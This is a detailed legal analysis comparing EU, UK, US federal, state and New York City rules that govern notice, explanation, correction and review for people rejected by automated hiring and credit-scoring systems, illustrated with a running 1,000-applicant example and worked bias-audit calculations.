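Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or only "assist" in making them, to inform those people that they are subject to the system. In the running example, the employer would have to notify all 1,000 applicants without being asked, including the 60 whose applications the recruiter opened. According to Recital 93, the notice should also describe the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

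Applicants would learn from the notice that the employer uses a screening system, but not how the system assessed them. Article 26(11) doesn't specify when the employer must give the notice, so a sentence on the application form might well be enough. The applicant with the garbled CV would then know that software might assess her, without knowing that it had rejected her.

Article 86 applies after a deployer has made a decision "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who suspects discrimination should be able to meet that last condition, because it depends on her own view of the harm.

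| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Applies only if no human takes a meaningful part | Can apply even if a human makes the decision |
| Who must ask | Nobody for the prohibition, the applicant for the safeguards | The applicant |
| What the employer owes | No automated decision without an exception, and safeguards if it relies on contract or consent | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
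| Must anyone reconsider? | Yes, if those safeguards apply and the applicant contests the decision | No |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Since GDPR Article 15(1)(h) covers explanations of solely automated decisions, Article 86 matters mostly when a human was involved in the decision. The 800 applicants below the cutoff would therefore rely mainly on the GDPR, while any of the 60 whom the recruiter rejected would use Article 86.

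The employer would have some difficulty arguing that the 140 unread applicants fall outside both sets of rules. If it argues that the process was not solely automated because the recruiter chose whom to read, it is describing a human decision based on the software's ranking. To avoid both sets of rules, it would have to argue that nobody made any decision about these applicants.

Suppose the recruiter looked at the application ranked 48th for a minute and rejected it. The employer would have to explain how the score and rank influenced the recruiter and give the main grounds for rejection. If the parser had left out the applicant's longest job, a good explanation would reveal the mistake. The GDPR would let her have the inaccurate data corrected, but Article 86 of the AI Act would not require the employer to rescore or reconsider her.

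### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published a regulation postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the duties of vendors and deployers, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 26(11) is in Section 3, so employers and lenders have sixteen more months before they must give the notice it requires. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the availability of standards, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date.

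Some applicants may have to wait longer because Article 111(2) sets a grace period for types of system lawfully on the market before the start date. These systems are exempt from the new obligations until their design changes significantly. The original wording of the grace period covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer that keeps using an old tool might not owe its applicants a notice even in 2028. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as changing its design. A vendor that trains a separate model for each client, as Pymetrics did, could find it hard to show that nothing significant had changed.

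### Does Article 86 already apply?

The argument that Article 86 already applies starts from the article's place in the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and the amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The legislators were choosing new dates that summer and could have postponed Article 86 too.

The main argument against applying Article 86 before December 2027 is that it covers only "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which makes a listed system high-risk, is part of the postponed chapter. Until then, an employer can argue that its software is on the list but is not yet legally high-risk.

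Article 6 also contains the exemption for minor tasks, which weakens any argument from an applicant that the list is clear enough without it. If Article 86 applied without Article 6, people could demand explanations in 2026 about systems that the Act would exempt in 2027, an odd result for a law meant to give companies more time. Employers would also have to explain systems before vendors had to help them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online compliance guide, points out that the deployer depends on the vendor's instructions for use, and the duty to supply those is postponed as well. The grace period is another obstacle, because any system in use today was on the market before December 2027.

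The arguments against Article 86 applying yet are stronger, but an applicant has a respectable case that it does, because the article is outside the postponed chapter. The AI Act Service Desk, an official EU site, gives no start date for the article, and the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline doesn't mention it. Neither source reports that a court or authority has settled the question. An applicant who wants an explanation now would do better to request one under the GDPR as well, since the GDPR is certainly in force.

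Data protection authorities may also act before the AI Act's duties begin. *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post published on 3 December 2026 by the privacy-software company Privacy Track, reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. The Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its action could help applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

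### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Someone rejected in January 2026 can therefore rely on the old Article 22.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B restricts decisions that use especially sensitive data. Article 22C sets out the safeguards for all significant automated decisions, and Article 22D lets ministers make further rules, including rules on what counts as meaningful involvement.

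Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Unless sensitive data is involved, an employer is no longer limited to the old article's three exceptions and can use almost any of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds. These include the employer's own "legitimate interests", if the processing is necessary for those interests and the applicant's interests do not outweigh them. An applicant could still argue that automation isn't necessary.

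The CJEU held in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition, but this is also of little use under the new British rules. UK courts may consider CJEU rulings made after 2020 but need not follow them, and the article the CJEU interpreted no longer exists in UK law. If the safeguards are in place, an employer whose software rejects the 800 will often be acting lawfully in the UK, even where no EU exception would apply.

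### What British employers must tell rejected applicants

Under Article 22C, a controller must give people information about the automated decisions it has taken about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention and enable them to contest the decision. The first safeguard is especially valuable to people who don't know they were screened out. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), interprets this safeguard as a duty to explain the actual outcome to the person, separately from the privacy notice, so they don't have to ask.

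The draft says employers should identify the factors that contributed to the decision and disclose whether it involved profiling or another company's data. They must also explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when they tell the applicant the outcome. The applicant with the garbled CV would learn from her rejection email that software had scored her. If the email listed "limited experience" as a factor, she would have good reason to suspect a mistake, because her longest job alone lasted four years.

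EU law has no equally explicit duty to write to applicants after an automated decision. The ICO regards the new safeguards as a clarification of the old ones, but the old list did not mention giving people information about the decision. On this point the British rules are better for people who don't know that an AI system screened them out, even though the rules drop the general prohibition on automated decisions.

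A reviewer must be able to change the result and should have access to the original facts as well as any new evidence. For the garbled CV, the reviewer would need to open the document the applicant uploaded. The employer must act on a request within one month, which it can extend by two more if the request is complex. An employer can easily fill a vacancy in that time, and the draft does not tell employers to hold it open.

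### When a recruiter reads only the top of the list

An employer can avoid the Article 22C duties by meaningfully involving a human, but the ICO applies this test to each candidate. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) rejects occasional spot checks because the decisions nobody checks remain automated. In one recruitment example that the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement, software ranks candidates and a recruiter then goes through every score, profile and set of responses before choosing.

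This approach protects the 140 unread applicants more clearly than SCHUFA does. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after analysis, that may influence what happens next. A ranking that determines which applications get read fits that definition. The employer in the example would then have to either review all 1,000 applications properly or give the 940 unread applicants the Article 22C information. It could object that a low rank only sets the order of reading, and the ICO's guidance cites no British court ruling on that objection.

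The same rules apply outside hiring. The draft's housing example is a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, then automatically allows or blocks a lease. The ICO treats that outcome as a decision.

### How employers handled the safeguards

The ICO's inquiries at 37 employers, mostly under the old Article 22, found that these safeguards were often missing. Its *Transparency and safeguards* describes an employer whose software scored each CV and application against the job profile to set the order in which hiring managers saw them. The employer's privacy policy said only that screening "may be automated", and candidates received no further information before or after the decision.

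Another employer used behavioural games to decide whom to interview. It had an online form for requesting human intervention, but the link to the form was in a privacy notice that it never directed candidates to. A third used a chatbot for first interviews, then emailed candidates about the decision and their right to human intervention. This was closer to what the law requires than most of what the ICO saw, but the employer had no process for handling the requests.

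These cases help explain an apparent contradiction in the ICO's findings. Its summary says many employers had standard procedures for contesting recruitment decisions, but the detailed findings report no widespread evidence that candidates could contest decisions or obtain human intervention. A company can have a written procedure that applicants can't use because they have never heard of it. Only two employers offered human review of recruitment decisions, and they offered it as a general way to settle disputes because they didn't believe their decisions were automated.

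Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested decisions. The regulator couldn't explain why. Some candidates may have been satisfied, but candidates would also rarely complain if they didn't know there was anything to challenge, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence that the tools work well.

### Guidance and enforcement in late 2026

The ICO's interpretation is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May, and the guidance will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October the regulator was still collecting evidence for that code. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.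 The safeguards are already law, but an employer can dispute how much detail a rejection email must contain.

Applicants have a new statutory route for data protection complaints, which took effect on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Organisations must make complaining easy, for example with an electronic form, and acknowledge complaints within 30 days. If the employer refuses to help, the next step is usually to complain to the ICO. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action.

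## American laws that require notice after a rejection

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, but two laws require companies to send a letter, called an adverse action notice, to some of the people they turn down. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 applies when an employer, lender or landlord relies on a report that another company compiled about someone. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 applies when a lender refuses credit, and it entitles the applicant to the lender's reasons. A company can't avoid either law by having an employee review the software's output and make the final decision.

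Only the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers jobs, and it is unclear whether it covers the scores that hiring software produces. Two job applicants raised that question in a California lawsuit in January 2026. Several states have written their own rules, but most take effect in 2027.

### How the FCRA works for a job applicant

Congress passed the FCRA because companies were selling files on people who had never seen them. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, by the applicants' lawyers (Sagafi, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026), recounts how Senator William Proxmire, the bill's sponsor, described a company with files on 45 million people that covered their drinking, adultery and marital quarrels. The law was also meant to help people who didn't know that a consumer report had caused their rejection. The Senate report on the bill pointed out that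 these people had no chance to answer what was said about them.

The FCRA regulates "consumer reports" and the "consumer reporting agencies" that supply them. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports to others. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, which the recipient is expected to use to decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance or work. The usual example in hiring is a background check.

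An employer that wants to use a consumer report must follow three steps in order. *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* sets out the first two, and *Requirements on users of consumer reports* sets out the third (both on govinfo).

1. Before obtaining the report, the employer tells the applicant in a separate document that it may do so, and gets written permission.
2. Before rejecting the applicant wholly or partly because of the report, the employer sends a copy of it and a description of the applicant's rights.
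3. After the rejection, the employer sends an adverse action notice, which names the agency that supplied the report.
4. The applicant can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The agency must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct its mistakes.

The copy sent before the rejection is the most useful part, because the employer can still change its mind. If the applicant whose CV the parser garbled received a report containing the extracted fields, she would see that her longest job was missing and could tell the employer while she was still a candidate. Neither the GDPR nor the new British rules gives her the data at that stage unless she asks. Landlords and lenders must send the notice after a rejection, but they don't have to send the advance copy.

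The procedure has gaps, however. The statute doesn't specify how many days the employer must wait after sending the copy, or require it to hold the job open during a dispute or reconsider afterwards. The applicant can see what the employer received, but she has no right to reasons, so she has to guess which part counted against her. Requiring her permission doesn't help much either, because she can lose the job by refusing, as with consent under the GDPR.

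Applicants can sue over a missing disclosure or advance copy. If the violation was wilful, they can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and possibly punitive damages. The notice after the rejection is harder to enforce because most courts, including a federal appeals court in *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006), have held that individuals cannot sue over it. That leaves enforcement to regulators.

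### Reasons for a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it does not apply to jobs. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not simply answer that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "Score 0.47, cutoff 0.50" would not be a lawful explanation.

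The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to find the principal reasons behind a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest below the average. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

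These methods can give different answers. Suppose a loan applicant's file is missing four years of employment, and the lender's system adds up points for three factors:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those just above the cutoff | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Income | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Repayment history | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
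| Total | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she falls short most on length of employment, by 0.06. The notice would list that factor first, giving her good reason to check her file. Compared with all applicants, she falls short only on income, by 0.02. A notice based on that comparison would be lawful, but it would omit length of employment, the factor that contains the mistake.

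The comparison with people who just passed seems better for someone contesting a refusal, because it relates to the cutoff she missed. Both methods are simple only when the score is a sum of separate parts. If the effect of income depends on employment history, for example, the lender first has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different estimation methods can produce different reasons. The lender must still give reasons, however complicated its model is.

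The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not give applicants a right to correct their data or to have a person review the decision. If a lender refused an applicant based on a credit report, she can dispute the report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). An applicant can also sue a lender that violates the ECOA for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

The ECOA applies wherever the lender got its information, which is its most useful feature as a model for hiring law. The FCRA applies only when an outside agency supplied a report, so an employer that builds its own screening system and uses only its own data is not using a consumer report, even if the system rejects the same people a vendor's would.

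### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, the hiring-software company, on 20 January 2026. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal and got no interview. The application page's web address included "eightfold.ai/careers", but according to the complaint nobody gave her the separate disclosure that the FCRA requires, or a copy of any report.

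Derek Mobley alleges discrimination in his case against Workday, but the applicants suing Eightfold do not. Their claim, as Lee and Loring (2026) put it, is that the algorithm "existed in secret". They need to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its scores are consumer reports, but not that the scores were biased or even wrong.

The complaint uses Eightfold's own publications to reconstruct how the score works. A language model first compares the applicant's experience with the job description, so it can recognise similar work under different titles. The system then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority, the applicant's resemblance to people who have done the job well, and the estimated likelihood that the applicant would join a company like the employer. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings combines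 the features into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5.

That scale has only 11 values, so if an employer scored 1,000 applicants, at least 91 of them would have the same score. A recruiter who opened 60 applications could easily stop partway through a group with the same Match Score. A report showing only "3.5" would then not explain why the recruiter read one applicant's file and not that of another with the same score.

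#### Is Eightfold a reporting agency?

Eightfold argues that it sells software that employers use to evaluate candidates themselves. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), its motion to dismiss describes a tool that employers build into their HR systems for internal use. Its later brief denies that the company compiles dossiers from third-party sources or sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). On this view, Eightfold is not a reporting agency, just as a spreadsheet maker is not one when a recruiter uses its software to rank candidates.

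The applicants reply that Eightfold does much more than supply a blank tool. Sagafi and colleagues say the company's privacy policy confirms that the platform takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. They also allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate them for other jobs. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that Eightfold says its platform works with data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide.

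The source of the data probably matters more than whether the product is called software. Eightfold's argument is strong if the data comes only from the applicant's CV and the employer's own records. It is weaker if a score relies on outside profiles or other employers' data, because the employer is then buying information it did not have. The statute also covers companies that "evaluate" information, not only those that assemble it, which helps the applicants. But if evaluating were enough, much ordinary business software might also be covered.

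A separate dispute is whether the score is a consumer report. Eightfold's documentation describes the Match Score as a measure of how well a candidate fits a particular job, not a stand-alone score for the person, which makes it look less like a report on someone's character. However, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint also alleges that the platform labels people "team player" or "introvert". Those labels describe personal characteristics. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, argues that a tool is more likely to be covered the further it goes beyond organising facts such as job titles and dates.

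The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to support the applicants' reading. In October 2024 it issued guidance that the FCRA often governs scores that employers obtain from third parties (Cooley, *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users*, 2024). According to the passages quoted in the complaint, a developer could qualify as an agency if it used data from public sources or other employers to generate scores, or collected people's data to train the scoring algorithm. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, FindLaw reports. The statute did not change, so the court has to interpret it without that guidance.

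The withdrawal could still affect how much Eightfold has to pay. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not wilfully violate the FCRA if it follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of the law. Even if a court rules that the Act applies to Eightfold, the company could therefore avoid damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, which are available only for wilful violations. Such a result would help future applicants more than the people already rejected.

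Eightfold moved the case to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 August 2026 on its motion to dismiss. She had not ruled by September, when Epstein Becker Green reviewed the case. At this stage a judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true, so a ruling for the applicants would let the case continue without deciding where Eightfold gets its data.

#### What a win would change

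If the applicants won, the employer in the running example would need permission from all 1,000 people before a vendor with a similar product scored them. It would then have to send a copy of the report to everyone it rejected partly because of the score, including the 800 below the cutoff and probably most of the 60 whose applications the recruiter opened. The employer already sends these people a rejection email, so adding a copy would take little work, but answering those who found mistakes would take more.

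The 140 unread applicants would have a good claim too. The FCRA's definition of an adverse action covers more than outright rejection. It includes any decision for employment purposes that adversely affects a prospective employee. The complaint also treats a lower ranking score as an adverse action. That seems wrong, because the score is supposed to be the report, and the employer would have to send applicants a copy of it before it existed. The recruiter's choice to stop reading at rank 60 is a better candidate for the adverse action.

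The suit also relies on California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975. The federal category of "investigative" reports covers only information from interviews with people who know the applicant, whereas California's covers the same kind of information gathered by any means. Fox Rothschild points out that this makes the California law a better fit for AI-assembled profiles. An individual can recover at least $10,000. The statute excludes class actions from this minimum, although Fox Rothschild warns that the difference from the federal amounts could be enormous in a class action. The minimum is therefore a bigger threat to a company when many applicants sue individually.

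### State rules in December 2026

The newer state laws apply to automated decisions directly, so it doesn't matter under them whether a score is a consumer report. But of the four states below, only Illinois already requires employers to tell applicants about AI in hiring. (New York City has a notice law of its own.)

| Law | What the applicant is told | Correction of data | Human review | Who can enforce it |
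|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice and disclosures if software materially influenced the decision | Yes, after an adverse decision | In some cases | Attorney General only |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Notice before use, and an explanation on request | Yes, on request | Only if the employer offers it instead of an opt-out | State privacy agency and Attorney General |
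| California civil rights rules, since October 2025 | Nothing | No | No | Applicants and the state civil rights agency |
| Illinois, since January 2026 | That the employer uses AI | No | No | Applicants and the state human rights agency |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | That they are interacting with the technology, unless obvious | No | No | Attorney General |

#### Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original law would have required employers to take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing in part that the law compelled speech, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. On 27 April, a federal judge suspended enforcement with the agreement of Colorado's Attorney General. The governor signed the replacement,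 SB 26-189, on 14 May.

Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, along with the yearly impact assessments. It instead requires disclosure and grants some individual rights. These provisions apply when software "materially influences" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). That wording can cover a recruiter who relies on a ranking, so an employer can't avoid the law just by having a human make the final decision.

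Colorado's law lets people correct inaccurate personal information after an adverse decision and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. For the applicant with the garbled CV, this is closer to what she needs than anything else in the table. But *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, points out that the law exempts many of the organisations likely to use such software and that individuals cannot sue. If an employer ignores her request, she depends on the Attorney General to act. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

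The start date of 1 January 2027 is not certain. Colorado published draft rules in August and took comments until 26 October. Epstein Becker Green reports that xAI's suit is still pending and that the company may seek an injunction within 28 days of the final rules.

#### California

California's privacy regulations apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they leave out many cases that Colorado's law would cover. A human counts as involved only if that person can interpret the software's output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations would probably cover the 940 applicants whose applications nobody read, but they might not cover the 60 whose applications the recruiter opened.

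Employers large enough to fall under the state's privacy law must notify applicants before using the technology, and must explain its logic and the outcome to anyone who asks. They must also let people opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception covers employers that let applicants appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Another covers hiring tools that only assess the ability to do the job, provided that they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that qualifies for the second exception can refuse both an opt-out and an appeal, so a rejected applicant may get only an explanation, and only if she asks for one. The regulations do not require the employer to write to her after the decision.

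The state's civil rights rules, by contrast, let a rejected person go to court but don't require notice, so they help only applicants who already suspect that software discriminated against them. The rules apply California's discrimination law to software that makes or "facilitates" an employment decision. Vendors may be liable as the employer's agents, according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*. A court can also consider whether anyone tested the tool for bias.

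#### Illinois and Connecticut

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, but it is unclear how much they must say. In May the state's human rights agency proposed that the notice should identify the product and its developer, and state why the employer uses it and what kinds of personal data it collects. The agency withdrew the proposal on 2 June and has not published another, according to Epstein Becker Green. The developer's name would have been especially useful to applicants, because someone rejected by ten employers could have discovered that the same company's software had scored her each time. She could not learn this from general notices about "AI".

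Connecticut's law, signed in May 2026, requires employers to include the product's name in the notice to applicants. The notice duty begins on 1 October 2027, and until the end of that year the Attorney General must give employers a chance to fix a violation before taking action. Employers can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software.

However, the duty as Epstein Becker Green describes it applies to technology that "directly interacts" with applicants. That clearly includes a chatbot that conducts a first interview, but arguably not software that scores a CV after the applicant has submitted it. An employer using such software could claim that it owes the applicant no notice. The duty also doesn't apply where a reasonable person would find the interaction obvious.

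## New York City's law on automated hiring tools and how employers complied

New York City has required employers to tell applicants about automated hiring tools since July 2023, more than four years before Connecticut's requirement takes effect. *Local Law 144 of 2021* also requires a yearly test of each tool for bias by sex and race or ethnicity. No other jurisdiction had required such tests of commercial software before. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mainly enforces consumer law, wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

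### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The DCWP's rules narrow this phrase to three situations:

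1. the employer relies on the output alone;
2. the employer considers several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other;
3. the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the recruiter's opinion of the CV 30% and a work sample 30%, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer covers it, although the same software still scores the same people. The law also doesn't cover a tool whose score counts for exactly half, alongside one other criterion, because the score doesn't outweigh that criterion. The rules don't require employers to write their weights down, so an applicant can't check whether the law covers an employer's tool.

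The SCHUFA ruling also makes the legal status of a score depend on how someone other than its producer uses it. In New York, however, the employer is the first to judge whether the law covers its own use of a tool, and the law gives applicants no procedure for disputing that judgement.

The employer in the running example is covered because it rejects 800 people on their scores alone. As under Article 22, it might try to avoid the law by dropping the cutoff and having the recruiter read down the ranked list. That would probably fail, because the rules expressly list a ranking as a type of output, and the 940 applicants the recruiter never read about would be rejected on rank alone.

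The law does not cover several of the ways people drop out of hiring. The rules apply only to systems in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or how much each one counts. This excludes yes-or-no questions with a fixed consequence set by the employer; tools that only transcribe text, such as one that converts a résumé from a PDF; and perhaps some CV parsers. A "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific position, so the rules also leave out people who never saw the advertisement or whom a recruiter's database search failed to find.

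### The yearly bias audit

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The test compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Black women and Hispanic men. It does not cover age or disability.

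For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate

If an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, the selection rates are 60% and 40%. Group B's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 60%, or 0.67, and group A's is 1.

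For a tool that scores people, the auditor instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. This can differ greatly from the share that passes the employer's cutoff. In the running example, 125 of 500 men and 75 of 500 women passed, an impact ratio of 0.6. Only the top 200 of the 1,000 applicants passed, but the median lies between ranks 500 and 501. If 250 men and 250 women scored above the median, the scoring rates would be equal and the published impact ratio would be 1.00. The audit would be correct by the city's formula but would not show the gap between men's and women's pass rates.

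Under Local Law 144, no bias audit result makes a tool unlawful. The DCWP's rules use an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" as an example. It scores 25% of Asian women above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool, though it might lose a discrimination case under other laws, which Local Law 144 leaves in place.

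The culture-fit example also shows how unreliable these ratios are for small groups. It includes only 12 Asian women, 3 of whom scored above the median. One more would have raised their ratio from 0.33 to 0.44. Partly for this reason, the rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the reason for the omission.

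### How pooled data can hide a disparity

Many employers use the same vendor's software, and the rules let them share an audit based on their combined records. An employer may rely on a shared audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, and the audit summary must explain where it came from.

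Combining records can make a disparity disappear. Suppose the job with the 0.67 ratio is one of two in the data:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.25 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |

The city's formula divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so for Job 2 it would give group B a ratio of 1 and group A a ratio of 0.80. For both jobs together, it gives group B 0.90, which is above the 0.8 below which American guidelines treat a ratio as a warning sign. Someone from group B who applied only for Job 1 would see that reassuring ratio in the published summary, although group A's applicants were one and a half times as likely to be selected for that job. Group B's advantage in Job 2 raises the combined ratio without improving her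 chances in Job 1.

Such disparities in individual jobs also occur in the records of a real vendor.

Pooling results across jobs can also show a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. For example, a tool might select half of the applicants for one job and a tenth for another, with the same rates for both groups. If 80 people from group A apply for the first job and 20 for the second, 42 of the 100 are selected. If group B's applicants divide the other way, only 18 of 100 are selected. The pooled ratio is then 0.43, entirely because the groups applied for the two jobs in different proportions.

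Pooling data is useful because a single job may attract too few people from a group for that group's ratio to mean much. But the rules don't require separate figures even for jobs with thousands of applicants. They also set no minimum for an employer's share of the pool, so an employer that contributes 1,000 of a pool's 100,000 applications can publish a figure that its own results barely affect.

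### What applicants can find out

Before using an automated hiring tool, an employer must post a summary of the tool's latest audit and the date it began using the tool in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the numbers of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. The employer may instead post a clearly labelled link to another site that has this information. The information must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The city keeps no central register of these summaries, so anyone comparing employers has to search each one's website.

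Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool on them, that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. They can send this notice by post or email, or put it in the job posting or on their careers page. A permanent notice on the careers page therefore satisfies the rule even if an applicant never reads it.

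The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation, but the rules make clear that Local Law 144 does not require an employer to offer an alternative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the provision when it describes it as a right to opt out of the tool. Someone with a disability may be entitled to an accommodation under other laws, but the employer can refuse a request from anyone else.

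A candidate can also write to the employer to ask what type of data it collects for the tool, where the data come from and how long it keeps them, and the employer has 30 days to answer. The applicant whose CV the parser garbled might learn that the employer collects work history from CVs and keeps it for two years. She would not receive her own extracted data or her score, so she would not find out from the answer that her longest job was missing.

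Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to tell a rejected candidate that the tool screened her out, whereas a lender must tell a borrower that it has refused her. The law also doesn't entitle her to reasons, a correction or an appeal. It supplies only part of the first of the five things a challenge needs, knowledge that a tool is in use.

The law was meant to let people use published audits to avoid employers with biased tools, which would lead employers to demand better tools from vendors. For this to work, a job seeker would have to read the audits before applying, understand the ratios in them and be able to afford to skip the job. She would also need to know how biased the employer's human recruiters are, but the law requires no figures on that.

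### The penalties

A first violation costs up to $500, as does any further violation on the same day. Later violations cost between $500 and $1,500 each. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit or a published summary is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a candidate notice.

It is unclear how violations are counted toward these amounts. If the employer in the running example failed to notify 1,000 city residents on one day, it would owe up to $500,000 if each resident counted separately, or up to $500 if the failure counted once for the whole job posting. The city collects the money. A candidate can't sue an employer for violating Local Law 144, although the law preserves any right she has to sue under other laws.

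### What 391 employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a study in which 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The researchers compiled a list of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and employers already known to have published audits. They then randomly selected 391 employers from those with a plausible connection to New York.

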